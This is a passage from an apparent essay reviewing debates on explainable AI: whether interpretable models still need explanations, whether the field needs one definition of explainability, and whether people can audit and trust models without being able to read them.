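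Explanations can also add information that a readable model lacks. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but have almost the same regression line, so nobody can tell from the line which dataset it came from. Similarly, the bank's formula doesn't contain the average income or savings of its applicants. A loan officer needs those figures to work out whether income or savings did more to put someone below the average score.

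Some of Leblanc's argument is weaker. He follows Rudin in saying that explanations are necessarily wrong, which isn't true of counterfactual explanations. He also credits explainability with measuring fairness, although an auditor can calculate fairness statistics without explaining any decision. If explainability is defined that broadly, it will complement almost anything. Leblanc hopes that explanations will make people's views of a model less subjective, which is optimistic given how often explanation methods disagree, though he cites evidence that feature-importance methods disagree less when there are fewer features.

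Leblanc calls for experiments on whether models that are both interpretable and explained have advantages, for instance in robustness and fairness. A direct test of the benefit to users would give people either an interpretable model or a black box, each with or without explanations. If explanations helped people with the black box but not with the interpretable model, interpretability and explanation would look more like substitutes.

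### Do we need one definition?

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition of explainability is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They draw on the social construction of technology, a theory about how different groups give the same technology different meanings. A bank's developers, customers and regulators may all ask for "explainability" but want different things. Ehsan and Riedl warn that imposing one meaning too early could stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions.

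*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) takes the opposite view, that it would be better to define the terms "once and for all". It recommends first comparing existing usages and agreeing on criteria for a good definition. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) calls the lack of definitions the field's main open challenge and notes that even feature-based explanations have no agreed formal definition.

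More precise definitions would help, but they wouldn't settle every disagreement. The marginal, conditional and causal versions of Shapley values all have exact definitions, and researchers still disagree about which to use. Papers can each define their terms precisely without all using the same definition. Ehsan and Riedl's claim is about the present stage of the field, so later experience could overturn it. If researchers adopted a common definition that made methods easier to compare and still covered what customers and regulators need, there would be little reason to keep waiting.

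### Can people get what they want without interpretability?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other aims, and that they can often achieve those aims without it.

Lipton argued that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. *Trust in AI* (2022) claims more generally that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the black box is both.

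Lipton also considers more demanding kinds of trust. Before handing control to a model, we may want to know which cases it gets right as well as how many. If it makes mistakes in cases that people judge correctly, keeping a human supervisor may help. But an auditor can check this by comparing the model's errors with people's, so even this kind of trust doesn't necessarily require a readable model.

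A bank could similarly measure accuracy by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, look for discrimination by comparing approval rates, and handle complaints by letting an officer correct the figures and run the model again.

Faults that nobody thinks to test for are harder to deal with. Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model, and testing on held-out records wouldn't have exposed it. Reading a model doesn't always help, though. In one of Lipton's examples, police use crime forecasts to decide where to send officers, which can perpetuate the over-policing of some neighbourhoods. Someone who understood the forecasting formula perfectly could still miss this, because the problem lies in how the police use the forecasts and collect the data.

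Krishnan claims only that people can often do without interpretability. The asthma case would refute the stronger claim that they never need it, but it doesn't refute this one. To find out how often people can do without it, researchers could plant faults in models and compare the number of faults auditors find when they can only run the models with the number they find when they can also read them.
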